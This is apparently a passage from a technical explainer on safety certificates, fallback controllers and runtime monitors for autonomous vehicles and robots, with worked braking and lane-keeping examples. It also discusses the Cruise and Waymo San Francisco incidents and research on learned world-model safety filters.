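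The shadow prices of the previous solution, which measure how strongly each constraint limited the reserve, still give a valid upper limit in the new state. Adjusting more controls and prices narrows the gap between the upper and lower limits, and the computer can stop whenever the gap is small enough.

Cai and colleagues tested this on a simulated car travelling at 15 m/s in a lane with 1 m on either side, planning 40 steps ahead. The computed range contained the true reserve in all 4,000 cases. The shortcut took a median of 2.0 ms, compared with 4.3 ms for solving the full problem. In the hardest 5% of cases it was slower, taking at least 10.5 ms against 5.4 ms for the full problem. With 60 steps, the typical speedup rose from about twofold to about fivefold.

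In all of these cases, an acceptable plan still existed after the push. The tests therefore show that the method measures the reserve accurately, but they don't show how often a large push would leave no acceptable plan.

The reserve accounts only for the size of the disturbance. Cai and colleagues keep the linear model, the shape of the disturbance set and the feedback rule fixed, and they assume that the shifting argument from the tube proof holds. On the sloping road, a program that used the flat-road model would report a reserve of 0.5 m at the centre. The true reserve with the same feedback is 0.05 m, because 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, and this is half the wind that the car faces. The program would overstate the reserve tenfold, and its output would not show the error.

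### Kinds of error

A certificate can fail in at least six ways, which call for different remedies:

| Error | Example | What it invalidates |
|---|---|---|
| A disturbance larger than the bound | A gust moves the car 0.6 m | The claim that the car stays in its tube |
| Wrong dynamics | The road slopes away from the centre | The calculated width of the tube |
| A missing variable | The steering takes effect one step late | The idea that position alone determines what happens next |
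| A wrongly labelled safe state | The car stops on a level crossing | The terminal set |
| A planner drawn to the model's optimistic mistakes | The planner picks the one manoeuvre whose drift the model underestimates | The evidence for the error bound |
| One error shared by plan and fallback | Both assume dry asphalt | The reason for having a fallback |

The first is the mildest. If a single gust moves the car 0.6 m from the centre, the feedback halves the error at each following step, and the car is soon back in its tube.

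A missing variable can be harder to spot than a wrong coefficient. Suppose each steering command takes effect one step late. The car's next position then depends on the previous command as well as on the present position, and the model has no place for that command. The table below compares the two feedback rules from the section on tubes, ignoring the steering limit:

| True system | Largest error with feedback −0.5*x* | Largest error with feedback −*x* |
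|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 0.2 m | 0.1 m |
| Sloping road (coefficient 1.45) | 2.0 m | 0.18 m |
| Steering one step late | 0.33 m | no limit |

The stronger feedback works better on the sloping road but worse when the steering responds late. In the late case, the stronger feedback corrects an error that the previous command was already about to remove, so the car swings to the other side. If the pushes change direction in time with the swings, the swings grow by 0.2 m every three steps until the steering reaches its limit. An engineer who knows only that the model is somewhat wrong can't tell which of the two rules is safer.

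Zheng and colleagues review fallbacks for what they call "known unknowns", events whose form designers know in advance but whose timing they don't. They find that researchers typically provide formal guarantees for methods that handle physical hazards, but rely mostly on testing for methods that handle unfamiliar situations and misread scenes.

A wrong model can label an unsafe state as safe or a safe state as unsafe. The first error is the obvious danger, because every step of the proof can be valid and the car still ends up somewhere unsafe. The second is usually just inconvenient, but it becomes dangerous when the car is already in a safe state and leaves it to look for another.

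Shared errors matter because the case for a fallback often depends on multiplying probabilities. If a plan fails on one trip in 1,000 and the fallback fails one time in 1,000 when needed, both fail on one trip in a million if the failures are independent. If black ice causes all the failures of both, they fail together on one trip in 1,000, and the fallback adds nothing. A fallback helps only to the extent that it relies on different assumptions, sensors or physics from the plan.

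### Planners that exploit the model

The earlier example of 20 equally good plans showed that picking the one that looks best tends to select a plan the model has overrated, even when the model's errors are random. A systematic error is worse. If the model badly underestimates the sideways drift of one manoeuvre in 100, and this makes that manoeuvre look best, the planner will choose it every time, however small the model's average error.

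Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes it as a value inversion, in which the model ranks two courses of action in the opposite order from reality. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how it arises when a planner repeatedly adjusts its actions to improve the predicted result. Nothing keeps the adjusted actions close to those in the training data, so they take the model into states that are rare or absent in that data, where its predictions are poor. Even small errors accumulate over longer plans.

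*CriticJEPA* (2026) adds that the search can favour inputs for which the predictions are too optimistic. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares the resulting plans to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to fool an image classifier. It cites an earlier experiment by Boney and colleagues in which the longer the planner optimized a plan, the worse its true result became, while the predicted result stayed high. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of the bad plans.

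*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found little evidence that a planner that uses gradients exploits a learned model more than planners that try random samples. On a simulated navigation task, the paper compared the return each planner predicted with the return it then received. Every planner was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 points with a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. The planner that used only gradients was slightly more optimistic than the others at the longer horizons, and combining it with sampling removed that difference.

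Much of this optimism came from the model's estimate of long-term value, which the researchers had deliberately trained to be high. The experiment is good evidence against blaming gradients in particular. But it compared the planners only with each other, so it can't rule out that they all exploited the model to a similar degree.

A planner's search cannot find an error larger than a bound that holds for every state and control available to it, but it may find one larger than a bound estimated from a sample. One remedy is to collect new data in the states the planner reaches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* retrains its model on corrected versions of the planner's trajectories. *SAFER* (2026) points out that in driving, deliberately exploring the regions where a model is uncertain would mean crashing. It therefore stages the failures offline, has an expert annotate them, and updates the model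 during operation on the states that the planner reaches.

### A pull-over with a pedestrian underneath

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, wrote a technical analysis that Cruise (2024) later filed with California's utilities regulator.

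The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached the pedestrian and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent concluded that this collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it either. The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, then almost immediately set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The Cruise car started moving because it was carrying out a fallback. Cruise's cars were meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person. After a side impact, which the software treated as less severe, they were meant to pull over in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

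To locate the impact, the software used the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors the software relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The track was inaccurate, and the software inferred that she was beside the car.

A second error kept the manoeuvre going. The taxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was meant to take it. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. The car stopped for good only after its left rear wheel had turned by a noticeably different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

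Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software responded to a side impact as designed, but that response depended on locating the pedestrian correctly, which the software had not done. Pulling over is a fallback if she is beside the car, but not if she is underneath it. Staying put would have been safer for her in either case, though the car would have blocked a lane.

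The car's response after the impact also relied on the tracking that had lost the pedestrian before it, so the same error made the fallback necessary and caused it to fail. The front of the car had just struck something, and Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company said the defect was that a car would try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after some collisions.

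### Waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, another operator of driverless taxis, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding.

This worked for most of the day. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that requests for confirmation rose well above normal at about 5 pm. Replies slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

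Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that not all of the stops were at dark signals, since some cars were simply stuck in traffic. (The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is probably a count of stops.)

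SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Each car's fallback was to stop and wait for help. This is reasonable if waiting is safe for a minute or two and help arrives within that time. How quickly help arrives depends on how many other cars are asking for it. Suppose the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. The queue stays manageable if nine arrive each minute, but if twelve arrive, it grows by two a minute. After 55 minutes, it holds 110 cars and a new request waits 11 minutes. Like the lane car's error, the delay is bounded only below a threshold, which here is ten requests a minute.

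Waymo acknowledges that its confirmation rules date from its early deployment and says it is refining them to match its present scale. The power cut affected the whole fleet at once, so confirmation requests that were normally spread over the day arrived together. A test with one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software.

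The label "safe" was also wrong. A car stopped in an intersection may protect its passenger but endanger someone waiting for an ambulance, so whether it has reached a safe state depends on whose safety the constraints cover. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing them might mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as though it were alone on the road.

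Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way of marking an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of these requests. Cruise's recall addressed the opposite problem, cars that moved when they should have stayed where they were. Both of Waymo's changes are specific to power cuts. In July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

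## Monitors and backup controllers

MPC builds the fallback into the plan, so the planner itself has to meet the conditions of the proof. Nobody can show that a large neural network or a human driver meets them. An engineer can still let such a planner propose actions and have a simpler component block any that would leave the system without a fallback.

### The Simplex architecture

A program can safely use a fast sorting routine that nobody has verified. It checks that the output contains the same items as the input, in the right order, and if the check fails, it runs a slow routine that someone has proved correct.

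The Simplex architecture applies this idea to control. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008) says this keeps the safety of the high-assurance controller while gaining the features of the high-performance one. Some AI safety proposals give a trusted backup policy the same role as the high-assurance controller. But a car can't inspect the result of an action before taking it, so the decision module, which chooses between the controllers, has to predict the result.

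The decision module can use a crude prediction of the system's next state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule. The engineer computes the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe, then shrinks it by the furthest the state can move in one time step. The module switches to the backup when the state leaves the smaller set. For example, a car with a top speed of 20 m/s and brakes that deliver 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it decides every 0.1 s, it can travel 2 m between decisions, so it should brake when 27 m remain.

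A backup controller can be crude. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, uses a predefined roll and pull (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Engineers disagree about how much to verify in advance. Some base the whole safety proof on the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Others check the backup's behaviour during operation and assume nothing about it beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that the second approach is safe even if both controllers are neural networks. In their case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

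Either way, the decision module and the backup must run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating-system fault crashes either of them.

### Simulating an action and then the backup

The set of recoverable states is as hard to compute as the invariant sets in earlier sections, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still names it as what limits the switching logic. Newer methods avoid computing the whole set by checking only the state the system is in. The basic loop is:

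1. Measure the current state.
2. Simulate the main controller for a time *T*ₛ, followed by the backup controller for a time *T*ᵦ.
3. If the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal set, let the main controller act and store the path.
4. Otherwise, run the backup from the last path that passed.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, and the filter checks once a second. Holding its speed for a second and then braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car after 20 + 25 = 45 m, so the filter accepts the action. A second later, the same test gives 40 + 25 = 65 m, so the filter rejects the action and the car brakes, stopping at 45 m as in the stored path. This is the shifting argument from MPC again, and it depends on having one path that passes the test at the start and on the simulation being right.

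Kim and colleagues compare three methods built on a simulated backup. Model predictive shielding follows the loop with *T*ₛ fixed at one update interval. A method called gatekeeper tries many values of *T*ₛ and keeps the longest that passes, which is 1.25 s for the car at the start. Gatekeeper accepts every action that shielding accepts.

Backup control barrier functions don't switch between controllers. They compute the smallest margin *h* along the simulated backup and choose the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies

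> d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

so the margin may shrink only in proportion to its size. For the braking car, *h* is the gap that would remain after a full stop. With *α* = 1 per second, the filter starts to brake when *h* in metres falls below the speed in metres per second. When *h* is half that number, it brakes at half strength. The driver gets a smooth slowdown instead of a sudden stop.

Fixing *T*ₛ at one interval can prevent a vehicle from completing its task. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a level crossing that lies between 30 and 40 m ahead, where it must not stop, and the filter checks every 0.1 s. Once the car has covered 4 m, driving for one more interval and then braking would stop it at 31 m, on the crossing. Shielding therefore brakes immediately, and the car stops at 29 m. It then can't cross, because any short move onto the crossing followed by braking would end there.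 From the 4 m point, gatekeeper finds that holding the speed for another 0.6 s and then braking would stop the car at 41 m, past the crossing, so it lets the car drive on.

Kim and colleagues saw the same effect in two simulations. In one, a robot had to get down a hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, repeatedly swept through. The robot's backup was to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car had to pass slower traffic. Its backup was to change lanes, which it never needed to do.

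| Method | Main controller in charge, hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Main controller in charge, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% of the time | No | 60.8% of the time |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The figures average only five trials per test, but the reason for the difference is clear. Searching for the longest *T*ₛ needn't be slow, because the method in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) only has to simulate candidate paths forwards. When Kim and colleagues simulated the candidates in parallel, a check in the hallway took 1.3 ms, the same as with shielding.

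Gatekeeper's fallback depends on a much longer prediction than shielding's because it follows the original plan for longer before the backup takes over, a drawback the table doesn't show. In both tests, gatekeeper's accepted paths kept the main controller in charge for 6 s on average before the switch, compared with 0.06 s or less for shielding.

### The simulation is a world model

These filters all rely on an accurate simulation, though they don't require a reliable planner. The original paper on shielding, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) adds random disturbances and acknowledges that safety then can't be guaranteed in general.

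On ice, with the simulation still using a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², the filter fails in the same way as the MPC planner did. It lets the car hold its speed for a second, and the car hits the obstacle at 17 m/s even though every component worked as designed.

Simulating a tube instead of a single path helps if the error bound is right. A learned simulator can replace the equations, as the next section describes, but someone still has to specify how large its error may be.

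### Fallback-Safe MPC

A fallback can also disappear because the controller no longer has a reliable estimate of the system's position. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies robots that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. In unfamiliar weather, that estimate may be wrong by any amount.

They assume that the dynamics are known, that disturbances stay within a known bound, and that some simpler measurement, such as speed, is always right. The simpler measurement alone can't do the job, since otherwise the robot wouldn't need the camera. The method has four parts:

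- The perception-error set contains the errors in the network's estimate that the planner will tolerate. Any error outside it counts as a fault.
- The recovery set contains safe states in which a controller can keep the robot using only the simpler measurement. An aircraft that has stopped on the runway is in such a state.
- The fallback tube contains every state the robot could pass through on its way to the recovery set, for all allowed disturbances and all tolerated perception errors.
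- The runtime monitor watches a score of how unfamiliar the camera images look, and raises an alarm when it is too high.

The designer chooses the size of the perception-error set. A larger set makes the planner leave more room in normal operation but triggers fewer alarms.

At every step the planner looks for two plans, a normal one that uses the camera and a fallback that doesn't. Both must begin with the same control. Suppose the planner finds such a pair at step 10 and the robot applies the shared control. If the monitor raises an alarm at step 11, the robot has already completed the first step of the fallback. It ignores the new camera estimate and continues with the fallback's second control. The planner computed that fallback at step 10, from an estimate that was still good enough.

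If the planner finds a pair of plans at the start and the monitor catches the first fault as it occurs, the planner finds a pair at every step until the alarm, and the robot satisfies its constraints both before and after the alarm. The theorem does not cover an alarm that comes one step late.

#### Calibrating the alarm

To choose a threshold for the monitor's score, Sinha and colleagues record complete runs for which they know the true state, find the first fault in each, and note the score at that moment. For a 5% miss rate, they set the threshold low enough that about 95% of these scores exceed it. Taking one score per run lets them use conformal prediction, as with the ten-second drives earlier.

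The guarantee for a whole run is

> Pr(every limit holds) ≥ 1 − *δ* − 1/(*n* + 1) − TV

Here *δ* is the chosen miss rate and *n* is the number of recorded faults. TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of first faults in the recordings and the distribution in operation. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and one if they don't overlap.

A poor score leads to false alarms but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The method requires examples of failure, at least 20 for a total risk of 5%.

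In a new environment, TV matters most, and nobody can calculate it without further assumptions. Sinha and colleagues make it zero by running the same planner during calibration, with an alarm based on the true state, and by drawing the calibration and test conditions from the same distribution. If the recordings contain only rain and the camera then fails in low sun, TV could be close to one, in which case the formula gives no guarantee.

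#### The tests

The first tests used a simulated drone with a perfect monitor, so they evaluated only the planning. The drone had to land using its camera. When the camera failed, an ordinary tube controller crashed the drone, while Fallback-Safe MPC broke off the landing and flew it up into open space.

In the second test, the drone had to cross a road 2 m wide while staying within a box. The box ruled out flying away, so the recovery set consisted of landing spots on either side of the road. The planner kept the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a fallback that ended on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed came down on the road.

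The main test used an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator, X-Plane 11. The network had learned from 40,000 labelled images, all taken on clear mornings. In all 20 runs where rain began after 20 s, the aircraft left the runway. The Fallback-Safe MPC planner tolerated errors of up to 7° in heading and 1.3 m in sideways position, and its fallback was to brake to a stop.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in mixed weather and tested it on 900 more. The miss rate stayed below its limit at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms even with a total risk of 5%. With a risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback cut short would have failed without it.

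Certifying the system took 100 recordings, whereas its network had needed 40,000 images and still failed in the rain. However, the certificate covers only one distribution of weather, and the method has no way to return a stopped aircraft to normal operation.

#### Later work

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses a similar design for robots that move among people. When the monitor flags a pedestrian's behaviour as unfamiliar, the planner discards the network's prediction and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach.

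The needless stops in the taxiing test show that some unfamiliar scenes are harmless. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring the safety requirement directly instead of how unfamiliar the input is. It also describes ways to make an unfamiliar image resemble the training data so that the system can keep working.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) replaces the faulty estimate during operation. In 54 simulated driving scenarios, the car was safe in all of them with perfect perception but in only 9 with the learned perception. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the other 45. The car still failed in the remaining 12, or 22% of all scenarios. In those 12, the set of possible states that the method had built from data did not contain the true state. This broke an assumption of the safety theorem, so the failures do not contradict it.

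Researchers have worked less on what to do after an alarm. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* finds that complex camera-based systems usually hand control to a human or brake hard, and that hard braking may be dangerous on a motorway.

### Monitors that check the proof's assumptions

A monitor can also test whether the system is behaving as the proof assumed. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors automatically. A theorem prover turns a verified model into arithmetic conditions that a computer can evaluate quickly during operation, and proves that the conditions are correct.

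Their running example is a water tank. A controller sets the inflow, and the model says that the level rises by inflow times time. If the tank is 1 litre short of full and the next check may be 2 s away, an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second is safe. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks the proposed inflow against this limit and replaces it if it is too high.
- The model monitor compares the measured level with the level the model predicted.
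- The prediction monitor checks, before the controller acts, that no deviation up to a stated size could cause an overflow before the next check.

The model monitor alone would react too late. If the valve delivers 0.6 litres per second instead of 0.5, the monitor detects this after 2 s, when 0.2 litres have already spilled. If the engineer allows for a deviation of 0.1 litres per second, the prediction monitor lowers the flow limit to 0.4, and the tank doesn't overflow. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible without some bound on the deviation.

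Simplex traditionally monitors the controls. ModelPlex also monitors compliance with the model (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) presents a later version of ModelPlex that allows for uncertain sensors. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the robot, so safety depends only on whether the model describes the physical world faithfully.

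#### Why a good record is not enough

A monitor checks the model only in the states the system has visited. For the lane car on the sloping road, the true system is *x*⁺ = 1.45*x* + *u* + *w*, and the model leaves out the slope. The monitor raises an alarm if the car is more than 0.1 m from its predicted position at the end of a step.

In still air, the car starts 5 cm from the centre. The slope causes an error of 2.25 cm in the first step and a smaller one in each later step, as the feedback slowly brings the car back. After 100 steps, the monitor has recorded 100 small errors, and the car is at the centre.

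The planner now chooses to move the car to 0.8 m in two steps of 0.4 m to pass a parked van. The first goes exactly as predicted, because the slope has no effect at the centre. The second should take the car from 0.4 to 0.8 m but takes it to 0.98 m. The monitor raises its first alarm when the car is 2 cm from the edge. If an outward push of 0.1 m follows, which the error bound allows, the car leaves its lane even at full steering.

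The 100 small errors are evidence only about the centre of the lane. To conclude that errors are also small at 0.8 m, the engineer needs a further assumption, such as the smoothness limits described earlier.

Moving out in steps of 0.1 m would have triggered the alarm at 0.43 m, with more than half a metre to spare. This works on a slope, where the error grows gradually, but not at the edge of a patch of ice.

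### The fallback must outlast the delay

Some time always passes between a fault and the moment the backup takes effect. The sensors have to register the fault, the monitor has to recognize it, and the brakes or motors have to respond. The certificate therefore needs this condition:

Whatever the main controller does during the delay, the backup must still be able to bring the system to a safe state under the actual conditions after the fault.

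For a car that holds its speed *v* during a delay *τ* and then brakes at a rate *a*, the distance *D* to the obstacle must satisfy

> *D* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*

At 20 m/s, half a second costs 10 m, which is the whole margin in the opening example if the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If the monitor and the brakes each take half a second, the car needs 60 m and hits the obstacle. The table gives the highest speed from which 50 m is enough, rounded down:

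| Total delay | Brakes deliver 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 m/s | 22 m/s | 14 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 24 m/s | 20 m/s | 13 m/s |
| 1 s | 21 m/s | 17 m/s | 12 m/s |

It is optimistic to assume that a controller that has just failed will hold the car's speed. If the controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for the half second, the car reaches 21.5 m/s and needs 56.6 m in total to stop. A filter that checks every command in time can prevent this, unless the same fault makes its checks wrong.

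Zheng and colleagues use the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which no control can prevent a failure. A monitor that recognizes the fault only after the system has entered this set is too late to help prevent the failure, even if it is perfectly accurate.

Learned controllers can add delays of their own. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that takes 100 ms to compute a batch of actions and then carries out one every 20 ms. Although it issues 50 commands a second, the first command in a batch is based on an observation that is already 100 ms old, and the observation is 20 ms older for each command after that. The robot model π₀ can carry out 16 actions over 0.8 s before it plans again, and new observations don't change those actions unless something interrupts them. A car that worked this way would travel 16 m in that time at 20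 m/s, so its monitor would have to run separately and be able to interrupt the actions.

Monitors that predict a failure can give a backup controller more time to act. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a monitor for a walking humanoid robot recognized falls under the strongest pushes an average of 0.58 s before the torso hit the ground. That may be long enough to soften the fall. But even the shortest warning has to be long enough, and the average doesn't give its length.

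### Gathering information while keeping a backup

If a car can see 50 m ahead and its brakes are known only to deliver between 2 and 8 m/s², it can drive no faster than 14 m/s to be sure of stopping in that distance, even if it brakes without delay. If a short test shows that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the limit rises to 22 m/s. The test is worth doing, provided that the car has a fallback throughout.

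*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) automates this reasoning. The planner first computes a cautious backup path, with a tube that covers every allowed parameter value and disturbance. It then generates detours that should reveal more about the unknown parameters and that rejoin the backup path at the end. It rejects any detour whose tube breaks a constraint or whose cost would exceed a budget for the whole mission. It picks the remaining detour expected to narrow the parameter range most, with a preference for short ones. If none remain, it follows the backup path.

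Earlier methods often added a reward for exploration to the planner's objective, and the engineer had to guess its weight. Here, the predicted gain in information only determines which safe detour is taken, so a wrong prediction can't remove the fallback.

Naveed and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with unknown air resistance. A 6 s detour narrowed the range of possible drag coefficients by 88%. The mission's objective value (lower is better) was 82.5% of the value for following the cautious plan throughout, because the drone could fly less cautiously after the detour. With two unknown coefficients, the ranges shrank by 34% and 88.8%, and the objective value was 81.3% of the cautious plan's. The first range shrank less because the drone was in a narrow corridor, where many detours failed the safety check.

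The guarantee assumes that the drone measures its state perfectly, that disturbances stay within a known bound, and that the equation for air resistance has the right form. It also assumes that the drone stays inside each tube it commits to. Computing a tube took between 0.1 and 1 s, and this time adds to the delay if the drone has to wait for it.

The method also treats the unknown parameters as constant. A drone's drag coefficient stays the same wherever it flies, but a tyre's grip depends on the road as well as the tyre. Testing a car's brakes on dry asphalt shows how well they work there, but the car still has to slow down again before a bend that may be icy.

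## Fallbacks checked inside learned world models

The backup filters in the previous section start from a measured state and simulate equations that an engineer wrote. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has only camera images, and nobody can write equations for how the bag folds or when its contents slide out. A learned world model can replace both the equations and the measured state, and researchers have begun to build filters and planners that search for a fallback inside such a model.

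### From images to a value function

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter from four learned parts:

- The encoder turns the current camera images into a latent *z*, which is a list of numbers.
- The latent dynamics predict the next latent from the present one and an action.
- The failure classifier gives each latent a score *ℓ*(*z*), which is negative if the failure has already happened, for example if there are sweets on the table. It learns from images that people have labelled.
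- The value function *V*(*z*) estimates whether any sequence of actions can still avoid failure.

The value function should satisfy this equation, in which *z*′ is the predicted latent after action *a*:

> *V*(*z*) = min{*ℓ*(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*z*′)}

*V* is therefore the worst score along the best available future. For the braking car, let *ℓ* be the distance to the obstacle, which is negative once the car has passed it. At 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop. From 30 m away it can stop with 5 m to spare, so *V* is 5. From 20 m away, *ℓ* is 20 but *V* is −5, because the car can't stop until it is 5 m past the obstacle.

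The fallback action is the one that maximizes *V*(*z*′). The filter predicts the latent that a proposed action would lead to and allows the action if *V* at that latent is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it executes the fallback action.

If *V* were exact, the states with *V* ≥ 0 would form the largest control-invariant set, which is the ideal terminal set described earlier. The filter would need neither a planning horizon nor a separate terminal set. In practice, a neural network learns an approximation of *V* by trial and error on the world model's predictions, so the real robot never has to try the dangerous actions.

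Nakamura and colleagues first tested the approximation on a simulated car steering around a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. They then started the car in 250 states from which an exact controller would have avoided the obstacle. The learned fallback avoided it from 240 of them, and a learned controller with access to the true state and dynamics did so from 246.

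The main test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model was trained on 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 in which the arm spilled the sweets. Nakamura and colleagues created a dangerous planner by training it on demonstrations that lifted the bag from its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With an ordinary bag, this planner spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not worsen the results of a well-trained planner, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

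The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags much like the old ones, while the latent dynamics had not been trained on how stiffer bags move. They say that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that it has no formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all be wrong.

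### Treating disagreement as danger

If the world model is too optimistic, so is the value function. Suppose the model has learned that the brakes deliver 8 m/s² when they actually deliver 5 m/s². At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, the learned value is 5 and the true value is −10. The filter therefore allows the vehicle to hold its speed even though a collision is already certain.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, one of which the car never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out and reappeared somewhere safe. A value function trained on these predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless.

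Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several extra models to predict the next latent and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure. Each model outputs a probability distribution, and the disagreement score subtracts the randomness that the models expect, leaving the part that comes from a lack of data. The combined score is

> min{*ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)}

where *u* is the disagreement, *ε* is a threshold and *κ* is a scaling factor. Because the value function uses this score in place of *ℓ*, the filter also avoids states from which every way out leads through unfamiliar territory.

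Seo and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the threshold *ε* from the disagreement on held-out recordings. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, because the recordings contain no unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on. In a test where all the training drives were safe, the filter recognized 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold and only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher.

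They also simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one:

| Filter | Success | Block dropped | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures but overrode more than a third of the planner's actions. It also lowered the failure rate when a real robot arm replayed 50 recordings in which a Jenga tower had collapsed. Seo and colleagues caution that a model can be wrong about familiar situations too, and that their ensemble is separate from the world model whose errors it is meant to reveal.

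### A zone where the ensemble agreed

Cao and Bansal built a case in which disagreement gives no warning. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below the threshold until the collision. A map of the score across the whole area showed no visible difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

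Every model in the ensemble had learned from drives in which a given command moved the car by the same amount. This is likely why they all wrongly predicted that amount, and therefore agreed.

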